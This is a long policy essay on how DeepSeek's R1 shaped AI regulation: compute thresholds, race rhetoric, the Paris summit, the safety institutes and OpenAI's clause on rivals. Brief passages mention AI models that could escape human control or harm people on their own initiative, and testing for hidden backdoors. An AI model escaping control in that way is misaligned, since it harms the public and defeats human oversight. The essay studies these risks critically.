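The Commission does not appear to have designated any DeepSeek model under the AI Act by early December 2026. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services. That decision placed no systemic-risk duties on ChatGPT's underlying model under the AI Act.

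On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk", which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The AI Act uses the same phrase, but TMTPost's news report *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) describes an internal framework and does not connect it with European law.

### California and New York

The United States had no federal threshold after Biden's order ended, and two states wrote their own. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, uses the same threshold as the order, 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train R1. Biden's order had left open whether these counted. R1 would still have fallen below the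 threshold, since its total was about a thirtieth of the limit.

California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. An earlier version of the bill covered some smaller models, but legislators removed them as one of several changes to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review, but it can only recommend changes. The argument that a threshold is just a first filter is therefore weaker in California, because a model below the threshold faces no second check under this law.

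The heaviest duties also apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above the compute threshold and avoid them.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025, came closer to dealing with distillation. It originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models that a developer had distilled from one of these, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. The timing means DeepSeek could have influenced the distillation rule, but it doesn't prove that it did.

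Even that rule probably would not have covered R1. It applied only if the larger model was above the threshold, and no known model exceeded it when DeepSeek trained V3. The rule would also have excluded the six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, because R1 was far below 10^26.

New York dropped the distillation rule before anyone could see how it would work on later models. Amendments in early 2026 brought the law into line with California's, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that they removed both the distillation rule and the cost requirement. According to Davis Polk, the final version counts further training and fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost two years after R1, and its threshold is about 30 times R1's training compute.

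## The language of an AI race

Resistance to an AI race, unlike a compute threshold, depends on whether people in governments and companies can propose waiting without sounding as if they want to lose.

Consider again a company that needs five months to repair a model that is dangerously good at planning cyberattacks. Waiting costs it roughly

extra chance of losing × how bad losing would be

Suppose each month of delay adds two percentage points to the chance that a rival gets ahead for good, so a five-month delay adds ten points. If falling behind would lose the company $10 billion in sales, it can weigh an expected cost of $1 billion against the damage a wave of cyberattacks might do. But if losing means permanent domination by China, almost no repair seems worth a ten-point risk.

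A good new Chinese model is evidence about the first of these factors. Calling the competition a race mostly raises the second, and people can call it a race without any new evidence.

### Race talk before R1

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) on 19 November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Defense Department rating to give the project national priority. All 12 members, from both parties, approved the report.

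They finished gathering information on 11 October, more than two months before DeepSeek released V3. Yet The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes them as already calling the two countries "neck and neck" in critical and emerging technologies, a category that covers much more than language models.

The new administration used similar language before the markets had reacted to R1. On 23 January 2025, Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. On 4 February the commission was still promoting its proposal, and Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. Neither the administration nor Congress planned much regulation at the time.

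### What people did with R1

Trump discussed DeepSeek on the evening of the crash, at a dinner for House Republicans in Miami. The official transcript, published by the US government (GovInfo, 2025), includes his famous line that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries", but he spent most of the passage welcoming the news. He said nobody knew whether the cheaper method was real, but if it was, American companies could use it too and get the same results for less money. He called this "a positive, as an asset".

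Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, used R1 to argue against one precaution, Biden's executive order on AI. According to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, Sacks wrote that R1 showed the race would be "very competitive" and that Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO", which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. He reasoned that China had not imposed similar restrictions, a claim that Fortune (2025) reported and disputed. The order's reporting rule for very large models can't have constrained many developers, since no known model had crossed its threshold by the end of 2024.

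The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner (2025) reported on the morning of the crash in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. Four days later Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's firm, explained in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* why such a moment might be welcome. Rampell wrote that the Soviet satellite did little except beep, but it frightened the United States into an urgent programme that put men on the moon by 1969.

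Senator Josh Hawley wanted to cut ties altogether. On 29 January he introduced a bill with three main bans, which the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) presented as a response to DeepSeek. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), does not name the company. It would have:

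- banned trade in AI technology with China after 180 days
- banned Americans from AI research in China or with Chinese universities, companies or public bodies, with fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for organisations
- banned American investment, after a year, in Chinese AI companies with links to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses.

The bill's definition of technology includes software, so the import ban would probably have covered R1's weights. The research ban had no exception for safety, so an American who worked with a Chinese university on preventing AI accidents would have risked the same fine as one who helped it build a better model. The ban would have removed some of the contacts through which each side can learn that the other is also worried.

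But Hawley's bill is poor evidence of what senators thought. In early February it had no cosponsors and no House counterpart, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025). Even its critics argued in terms of winning the AI race. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) objected that the bill might stifle innovation and damage American technical dominance.

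### From OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan

The White House asked companies and the public for ideas for a national AI plan, and OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March. It named DeepSeek repeatedly. R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models", the company wrote, but the release mattered "as a gauge of the state of this competition". OpenAI then argued from the competition to the rules:

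1. DeepSeek shows that the American lead is narrow and shrinking.
2. States are writing their own AI laws, which are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.
3. These laws therefore burden American companies and help China.
4. Companies that join a voluntary federal partnership should be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in California's bill SB 1047.

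The second step is plausible, especially for an open-weight model that people can run without further contact with DeepSeek. The third is true only if the laws delay American companies significantly. A two-week delay to a release would hardly threaten a lead of several months, but a six-month delay might. OpenAI also stood to gain from the exemption, whatever China did.

The company proposed that federal agencies test models, develop standards and share intelligence about threats, but all on a voluntary basis. Other submissions brought up China too. Just Security found concern about Chinese progress in nearly every one it reviewed.

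In July, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and continues, "Just like we won the space race, it is imperative" to win this one. Neither the introduction nor the passage on open-weight models mentions DeepSeek, although R1 would have been the obvious example in the latter.

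The plan gave OpenAI less than it had asked for on state laws. The White House told agencies to consider limiting AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, but said they should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Overriding state law would have required an act of Congress, as OpenAI acknowledged.

The plan also includes a good deal of safety research. In AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration admits that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it proposes programmes to understand and control models better. It argues that the armed forces can't easily use systems they can't predict. Race language thus leaves room for safety work that makes a model more useful, but much less room for precautions that only delay a release.

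| Date | Document or speech | Does it name DeepSeek? | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US–China commission's report | Predates V3 and R1 | A national programme to reach AGI first |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump's Miami speech | Yes | More competitive American companies |
| 29 January 2025 | Hawley's bill | Only in the press release | An end to AI ties with China |
| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI's submission | Yes, repeatedly | Relief from state AI laws |
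| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Not in its introduction | Less regulation and faster building |

### The case for a truce

Two law and philosophy scholars, Goldstein and Salib (2025), thought that R1 supported the opposite policy. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, they doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced o3, but argued that if China had, the United States should race less.

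They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, should probably run. If both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it. For this to carry over to AI, four things have to be true:

1. Winning is worth a great deal and losing is terrible.
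2. The closer the competitors are, the less either can count on winning.
3. Both sides dislike the risk of ruin more than they like the chance of dominance.
4. They can agree to stop, and each can trust the other to keep to the agreement.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a country values dominating at +100, being dominated at −100 and sharing the benefits of AI at +20. If its chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth

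100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100

With a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 80, so the country should race. At 50%, racing is worth nothing and the truce is better. The two options are equally good at 60%. The other country makes the same calculation with its own chances, so both prefer a truce only if each has between a 40% and 60% chance of winning.

If being dominated counts as −300 instead of −100, the break-even point rises to 80%, and both countries prefer a truce between 20% and 80%. The people who most fear losing to China therefore have the strongest reason to want an agreement, if one is available. Goldstein and Salib accept that without one, each side should "run like mad".

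One objection is that AI has no finishing line. A country whose AI is 5% better might gain 5% of the world's income, but one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%, because it can reinvest its early gains in better AI. One reply is that extra effort in such a race helps a country most when it is already well ahead. When two countries are nearly tied, extra effort gains little, and the rival can match it.

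That reply covers only the immediate return. If leads compound, a small lead today may be valuable because it produces a larger one in three years, and when the two countries are nearly tied, a small push could decide which of them gets it. Matching the rival's investment might cancel out the advantage, but then both countries have to keep investing and remain in the race they were supposed to avoid.

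The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal control for both governments. To prevent cheating, they want inspections like those under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, although they concede that those inspections have broken down. They expect the best AI to need large, conspicuous computing clusters, and they would settle for checking that no other laboratory had overtaken the joint one.

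R1 makes this more difficult for the same reason that it makes compute thresholds less reliable. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving, a secret project can fit in a smaller building every year. The joint laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every private company in both countries, so it might have no more time for safety than OpenAI has. Hawley's bill would also have made the laboratory illegal.

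Race language itself weakens the fourth premise, because a Chinese official who reads that the United States seeks "global dominance" has less reason to believe an American offer to share.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed an alternative that requires less trust. They argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any major power would sabotage a rival's project to build AI strong enough to dominate it, first by hacking the project and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing to build such AI, just as nuclear powers have little to gain from striking first. On this view, an American Manhattan Project for AI would be a mistake because it would provoke sabotage.

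The threat of sabotage lowers the leader's chance of winning the race. A country's chance might fall from 90% to 50%, and it would then prefer a deal even though its technology was far ahead. Deterrence could therefore work without the near-tie that Goldstein and Salib's argument requires.

Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to notice the other's project in time. A training run as small as V3's would be easy to miss, and bombing a data centre would not affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Supporters can answer that the AI they fear would need far more chips. That is probably true for the first country to reach a dangerous capability, but it becomes less true for each country that follows.

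Governments with missiles should worry more about false alarms than companies that copy their rivals do. When investors misread DeepSeek's costs in January 2025, Nvidia's shareholders could wait for the price to recover. If a government misread a technical report, misjudged a rival's progress and attacked a data centre, it could start a war.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

The Soviet Union's Sputnik 1, launched on 4 October 1957, was the first artificial satellite, whereas R1 was a cheaper version of something OpenAI had already been selling for months. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told a House subcommittee that the Sputnik comparison was "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He pointed out that DeepSeek's work was about eight months behind the best American models, that anyone could download it, and that it relied on American chips and research, whereas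 Sputnik was a secretive Soviet project. His eight-month estimate applies to V3, and R1 was closer to the American models but still behind them.

CSIS adds that a satellite launch is a single event, while AI companies keep overtaking and borrowing from one another. It still treats AI as a race, concluding that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet" and that the United States should invest more to prevent one. Fist, too, wanted the country to outmanoeuvre China in a race for AI superiority.

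Others thought the alarm had more to do with the United States itself. The writer Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, attributed the Sputnik comparison to American neuroses. Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French think tank Ifri, placed the alarm in a series of similar scares, over Russia, then Japan, then the advanced Chinese chip in a Huawei phone in 2023. He argued that Washington regularly singles out an adversary because the contest helps its technology sector grow, and he called the industry's surprise at R1 feigned.

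Pajot is right that such alarms recur and that the developer's nationality mattered. He notes that American researchers soon built an open reasoning model for less than $50 and that hardly anyone cared. That sum paid only for adapting an existing model, so the better comparison is Google's cheap reasoning model of December 2024, which also caused no panic.

The claim that the surprise was feigned is much weaker. Investors who sold Nvidia at a 17% loss were not pretending to be surprised. Fist also mentions the Huawei phone, but he says both surprises happened because the government had too few people who could assess foreign technology, even though DeepSeek had published its research. More likely, people were really surprised and some of them then found the surprise useful. On 26 March, thirteen days after OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, Pajot himself published a warning that large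 technology companies might use the panic to lobby for deregulation.

### New evidence for an old argument

The idea of an AI race predates R1. The commission had called for a race in November 2024, and Trump had made AI dominance official policy four days before the crash. The idea also did not depend on R1, since the White House introduced its Action Plan in July 2025 without mentioning DeepSeek.

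The size of the American lead seems to have had little effect on calls to go faster. The commission called for a race when many strategists thought the United States was about two years ahead, and OpenAI called for lighter rules because the lead was narrow. If a long lead and a short one both justify going faster, evidence about the lead can't be the main reason for doing so.

R1 gave supporters of a race a vivid example to use against particular rules. Sacks used it that way within days, and OpenAI did so within two months. That probably made caution harder to defend in Washington. It is difficult to tell how much harder, because the administration had started removing AI rules before most officials had heard of DeepSeek, and because R1 also prompted Goldstein and Salib to argue for a truce.

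The argument outlasted the shock. A year later, Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, called the shock a Sputnik moment that had "sputtered". That same month, Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race through too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). In July, he cited a new Chinese model to argue against a proposal to let the government block unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

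## Safety work in governments and companies

Talk of an AI race does the most harm when people act on it, and safety testing is an obvious thing to cut in a hurry. Testing takes time and can reveal reasons to delay a release, and customers rarely notice when a company does less of it. Governments and companies had spent the fourteen months before R1 building up this work. They assumed that a handful of developers, not including DeepSeek, would make all the most dangerous models and would cooperate with testers.

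### What existed in late 2024

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration (Chatham House, *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek*, 2025). Britain also launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, whose scientists test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and check how easily users can get round a model's protections. The United States set up its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Neither institute could block a release, and both relied on companies to cooperate. Biden's 2023 order legally required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government.

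At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) explains in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that each company was to set red lines, or abilities it would consider too risky, and plan what to do if a model reached one. In the resulting documents, known as frontier safety policies, companies mostly promise that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, they will not release it until certain protections are in place.

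Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. In December 2024, a month before R1, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed similar promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to have testers attack their models, to be open about what the models could and couldn't do, and to set up internal safety teams. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, led the effort. Singer thinks this backing gives the promises weight, because a voluntary pledge the alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020 helped lay the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

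The Chinese commitments, unlike the Seoul text, mention appropriate safety measures for open-source projects. But they put much less emphasis on red lines than the Seoul text does, so although DeepSeek had promised to test R1, it did not have to name any result that would stop it from publishing the weights.

### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The title of the order he signed three days later, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the reason. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had already promised the repeal, so R1 can't have caused it, although Sacks cited R1 a week after the revocation as proof that Trump had been right.

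The order's reporting rule had not yet applied to any known model, so the government lost a way to get test results from larger future models. Chatham House saw a broader loss, since people had treated the order as the blueprint for American AI policy at home and abroad. It expected the United States to leave a gap in international safety leadership and hoped Britain and the EU would fill it at the next summit.

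### The Paris summit

France hosted that summit, which it called the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February, two weeks after Nvidia's share price crashed. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the summit's move away from safety. The hosts invited 100 countries and hung banners promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They gave little prominence to the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 scientists had summarised what researchers know about AI's risks. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish their safety policies in time for Paris, but the programme had no session to check whether they had.

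The broad programme of the Paris summit pushed safety aside, and nobody designs four days of scientific and cultural events for 100 countries in the three weeks after a model release. DeepSeek may well have dominated conversation, but this timing counts against the claim in New America's *DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025), published four days before the summit, that DeepSeek had upended the agenda. Soder (2025), in *AI Action summit in Paris*, named both DeepSeek and Trump as reasons the setting had changed, and added that the EU had begun to soften its ambitions after a 2024 report on European competitiveness.

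In the summit's best-known speech, Vice President JD Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would unfairly benefit the companies already on top. He also said that the future of AI is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Near the end, he added that not all safety concerns should be dismissed (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*).

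Vance never mentioned DeepSeek, but he warned his hosts about cheap technology from authoritarian countries, citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, mentioned R1's release alongside this warning, and Vance's audience very likely made the same connection. But he was warning them against buying Chinese products. His case against regulation rested on American start-ups, free speech and European red tape, and he could have made it without R1.

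Sixty countries, including China, signed the closing statement, which called for AI to be open, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain declined. Law Gazette reported that the US gave no formal reasons, but the two governments seem to have objected to opposite things. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but thought it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same explanation to the House of Lords five months later. The government denied that it was following Washington. An analyst at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to see what the government disagreed with in the statement.

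The lack of a session on company policies at the Paris summit probably mattered more than the missing signatures on its statement. The statement committed nobody to any particular test or safeguard, but the Seoul commitments included a specific request for companies to meet by the summit.

In *At Paris AI Summit, Speed V. Risk*, The Cipher Brief asked Colin Shea-Blymer, a Georgetown University researcher who attended the summit, whether DeepSeek and China were behind the wish to drop the guardrails. He agreed that this "us-versus-them" view was driving the race, but recalled that Trump's first order on AI, in 2019, had covered both competition and safety. He thought safety had dropped out since then partly because it had become a partisan issue in the United States, and that politics was shaping the discussion as much as technology was.

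### Europe's investment plan and liability proposal

On the second day of the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the EU would contribute €50 billion and companies and investors the rest. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training the most complex models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that past summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was about action.

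Euronews (2025) presented the money as a response to ChatGPT and DeepSeek. R1 may have helped von der Leyen argue that the race was "far from over", since it showed that a latecomer could catch up. But a model trained on 2,048 chips seems a weak reason to build gigafactories, unless the Commission agreed with Amodei that more efficient training makes large numbers of chips more valuable.

The same day, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw its AI Liability Directive, a September 2022 proposal to help people sue over harm from AI. Someone injured by an AI system normally has to prove that the company's fault caused the injury, but the company holds the evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the proposal would have let a court order the company to hand over technical documents if the claim was plausible. Once the victim had proved the other parts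 of the case, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. Such rules would give companies a financial reason to be careful even where no regulator is checking.

The Commission said it withdrew the AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported that it added the directive to its list of withdrawals in the final version of its annual programme, after Vance's criticism. The timing suggests a link, and Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called the decision a surprise. But the list contained 37 proposals, and the directive was already in trouble. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that in 2024 it faced resistance and worries about overlap with new product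 liability rules. Verfassungsblog concluded that American pressure may have influenced a decision that was likely anyway. None of these accounts gives DeepSeek as a reason.

The directive had never been in force, so the protection Europeans lost was a future one. The revised product liability rules cover software, but only for certain kinds of harm.

### New names for the safety institutes

On 14 February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that it dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not with bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute also gained a new team on criminal misuse.

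Kyle announced the new name, which many people took as a retreat, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. The speech is one of the few official texts from these months that mention DeepSeek, which Kyle used as his example of how suddenly AI can advance. He praised American companies for taking security seriously and then told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The British government would share the results with allies but not publish them. When a member of the House of Lords asked what risk DeepSeek posed to national security, Vallance (2025), in *National Security*, pointed to this testing.

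Kyle also warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and cited the International AI Safety Report that the Paris organisers had sidelined three days earlier. Kyle (2025) repeated the report's warning in a letter to a parliamentary committee, so the change of name did not mean the government had stopped worrying about AI that acts against people's wishes.

Britain's planned AI law did worse, as the government delayed it indefinitely. On 3 February, two weeks after R1, Kyle (2025), in *The Government response to the Call for Views*, had still been promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Many commentators attributed the delay to a wish to please Trump and avoid tariffs, but Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* casts doubt on this convenient explanation and looks for domestic causes. A week before R1, the government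 had published a plan to make AI a source of economic growth. In July 2025, Twycross said the government still intended to legislate.

The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. It would also focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

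The statement also told CAISI to evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries, compare their abilities with those of American models, and look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. It doesn't name DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was one of the most obvious companies to start with. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. That is roughly right for testing, but CAISI's job of opposing foreign regulation could work against safety.

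### Altman's earlier releases

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted about R1 on the evening of 27 January, within hours of the crash. He called it "an impressive model" and said OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models". He added that "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* quotes the post.

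Altman's statement is the most direct evidence that R1 made an American company hurry. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI tested its models less, because Altman did not say which releases he meant or where the time would come from. A company can save two weeks by shortening safety tests or by launching a product with fewer features. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have rushed o3, which it released nearly four months after announcing it in December 2024.

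The Decoder mentioned reports in April that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. If the reports are right, the cuts are more serious than Altman's post. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the cuts may have begun long before anyone there was worried about DeepSeek.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of its frontier safety policy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cyber abilities, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" capability if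 it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development.

The new version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if

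- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause depends on an argument about marginal effects. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon without AI and a 5% chance with help from OpenAI's model. Safeguards that deny it this help lower the chance by four percentage points. If a rival then publishes an equally helpful model that anyone can download, the group has a 5% chance whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's safeguards inconvenience honest biologists without stopping the group.

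If OpenAI's model is better than its rival's and would raise the group's chance to 8%, the safeguards still prevent three percentage points of risk, and OpenAI should keep them under its own conditions. How far OpenAI can relax its safeguards therefore depends on how closely the two models match at one particular dangerous task, which is difficult to measure. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed by about six months over V4 Pro's general abilities, which are much easier to test than skill at making weapons.

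The requirement to stay more protective than the rival gives less protection than it seems to. If the rival's model has open weights, users can strip out its safeguards, and almost any safeguard on OpenAI's own servers would count as more protective. A careless enough rival could lower the minimum nearly to zero. If several companies adopted clauses like this, the least careful developer would set the minimum for all. Soder had warned before the Paris summit that without some reward for keeping voluntary promises, the most irresponsible companies would set the industry's standards.

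The marginal argument also fails for models that cause harm on their own initiative, which OpenAI's policy covers too. Two models that might each escape human control are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a second helpful model adds little for a terrorist who already has one. A rival's failure to control its model also does not make OpenAI's safer. Applied honestly, the first condition should therefore rule out lowering these safeguards because of a rival. But OpenAI's leaders, who would gain from a faster release, decide whether the conditions are met, after advice from an internal group whose members they appoint.

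Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The argument for the clause is that a company that keeps expensive safeguards after they have stopped protecting anyone will lose customers to a less careful one, and if it is going to lower them, it is better to do so openly and by rules it published in advance.

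Under a less prominent passage, rivals' models can also affect ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's internal group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have reached the same thresholds. The passage does not repeat the requirement to tell the public.

R1 could not have triggered the clause. OpenAI wrote that even its own most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, and R1 was only about as good as o1. But R1 made it much easier to imagine the situation the clause covers, in which a company outside OpenAI's influence is only a few months behind and publishes its models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" without naming DeepSeek. The framework itself mentions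 the growing number of developers and the speed at which reasoning training produces new models. OpenAI had named DeepSeek repeatedly in its submission to the White House a month earlier, so it was clearly paying attention to the company.

### What R1 could have caused

| Change in 2025 | Did those responsible name DeepSeek? | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, 20 January | No | Republican platform of 2024 |
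| Altman's promise of earlier releases, 27 January | Yes | None apparent |
| US refusal to sign in Paris, 11 February | No | The new administration's policy |
| British refusal to sign in Paris, 11 February | No | Growth policy, or relations with Washington |
| Withdrawal of EU liability proposal, 11 February | No | Long disagreement, perhaps American pressure |
| British testing of models from any country, 14 February | Yes, in the same speech | More capable foreign models generally |
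| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 15 April | Not in its announcement | More developers and faster releases |
| American testing of adversaries' models, 3 June | No | Rivalry with China generally |

Most of the governments' retreats from safety commitments have good explanations other than R1. The election had already decided American policy, and several of the changes in Europe happened around the time of Vance's visit. R1's influence is easier to see in the decisions to test foreign and open models, which expanded safety work. Among the companies, by contrast, R1 seems to have encouraged haste at OpenAI and probably helped prompt a clause that weakens the company's promises.

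Britain is a partial check on this because it went through the same shock without a change of government. It kept its AI safety institute, told the institute to test more models, and played down the word "safety", while its AI bill stalled. That looks like a milder version of what happened in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because British ministers also had to deal with the new American administration.

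Testing institutes could download the new Chinese models without asking because the weights were open, but they could no longer count on persuading the developer to fix the problems they found.

### What continued and what grew

Both institutes survived. The British one tested Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, according to a minister's speech published by the UK government (2026), and examined Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI in July of that year. By then, the work that Kyle and Lutnick ordered in 2025 had become routine.

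The EU's AI Act and later laws in California and New York turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company protects models covered by the AI Act, and OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework alongside it. A clause in OpenAI's own policy still lets it relax that policy when a rival misbehaves, but the clause doesn't exempt it from the law.

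In China, DeepSeek signed a joint pledge in December 2024 and published a summary of its own policy on systemic risk in December 2026. The policy covers subjects close to the red lines that the pledge had mostly avoided. Publishing a policy is not evidence that a company follows it, whether the company is Chinese or American.

The two governments have also started to talk. In January 2025, Singer could cite little beyond an agreement between Biden and Xi that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and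 China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

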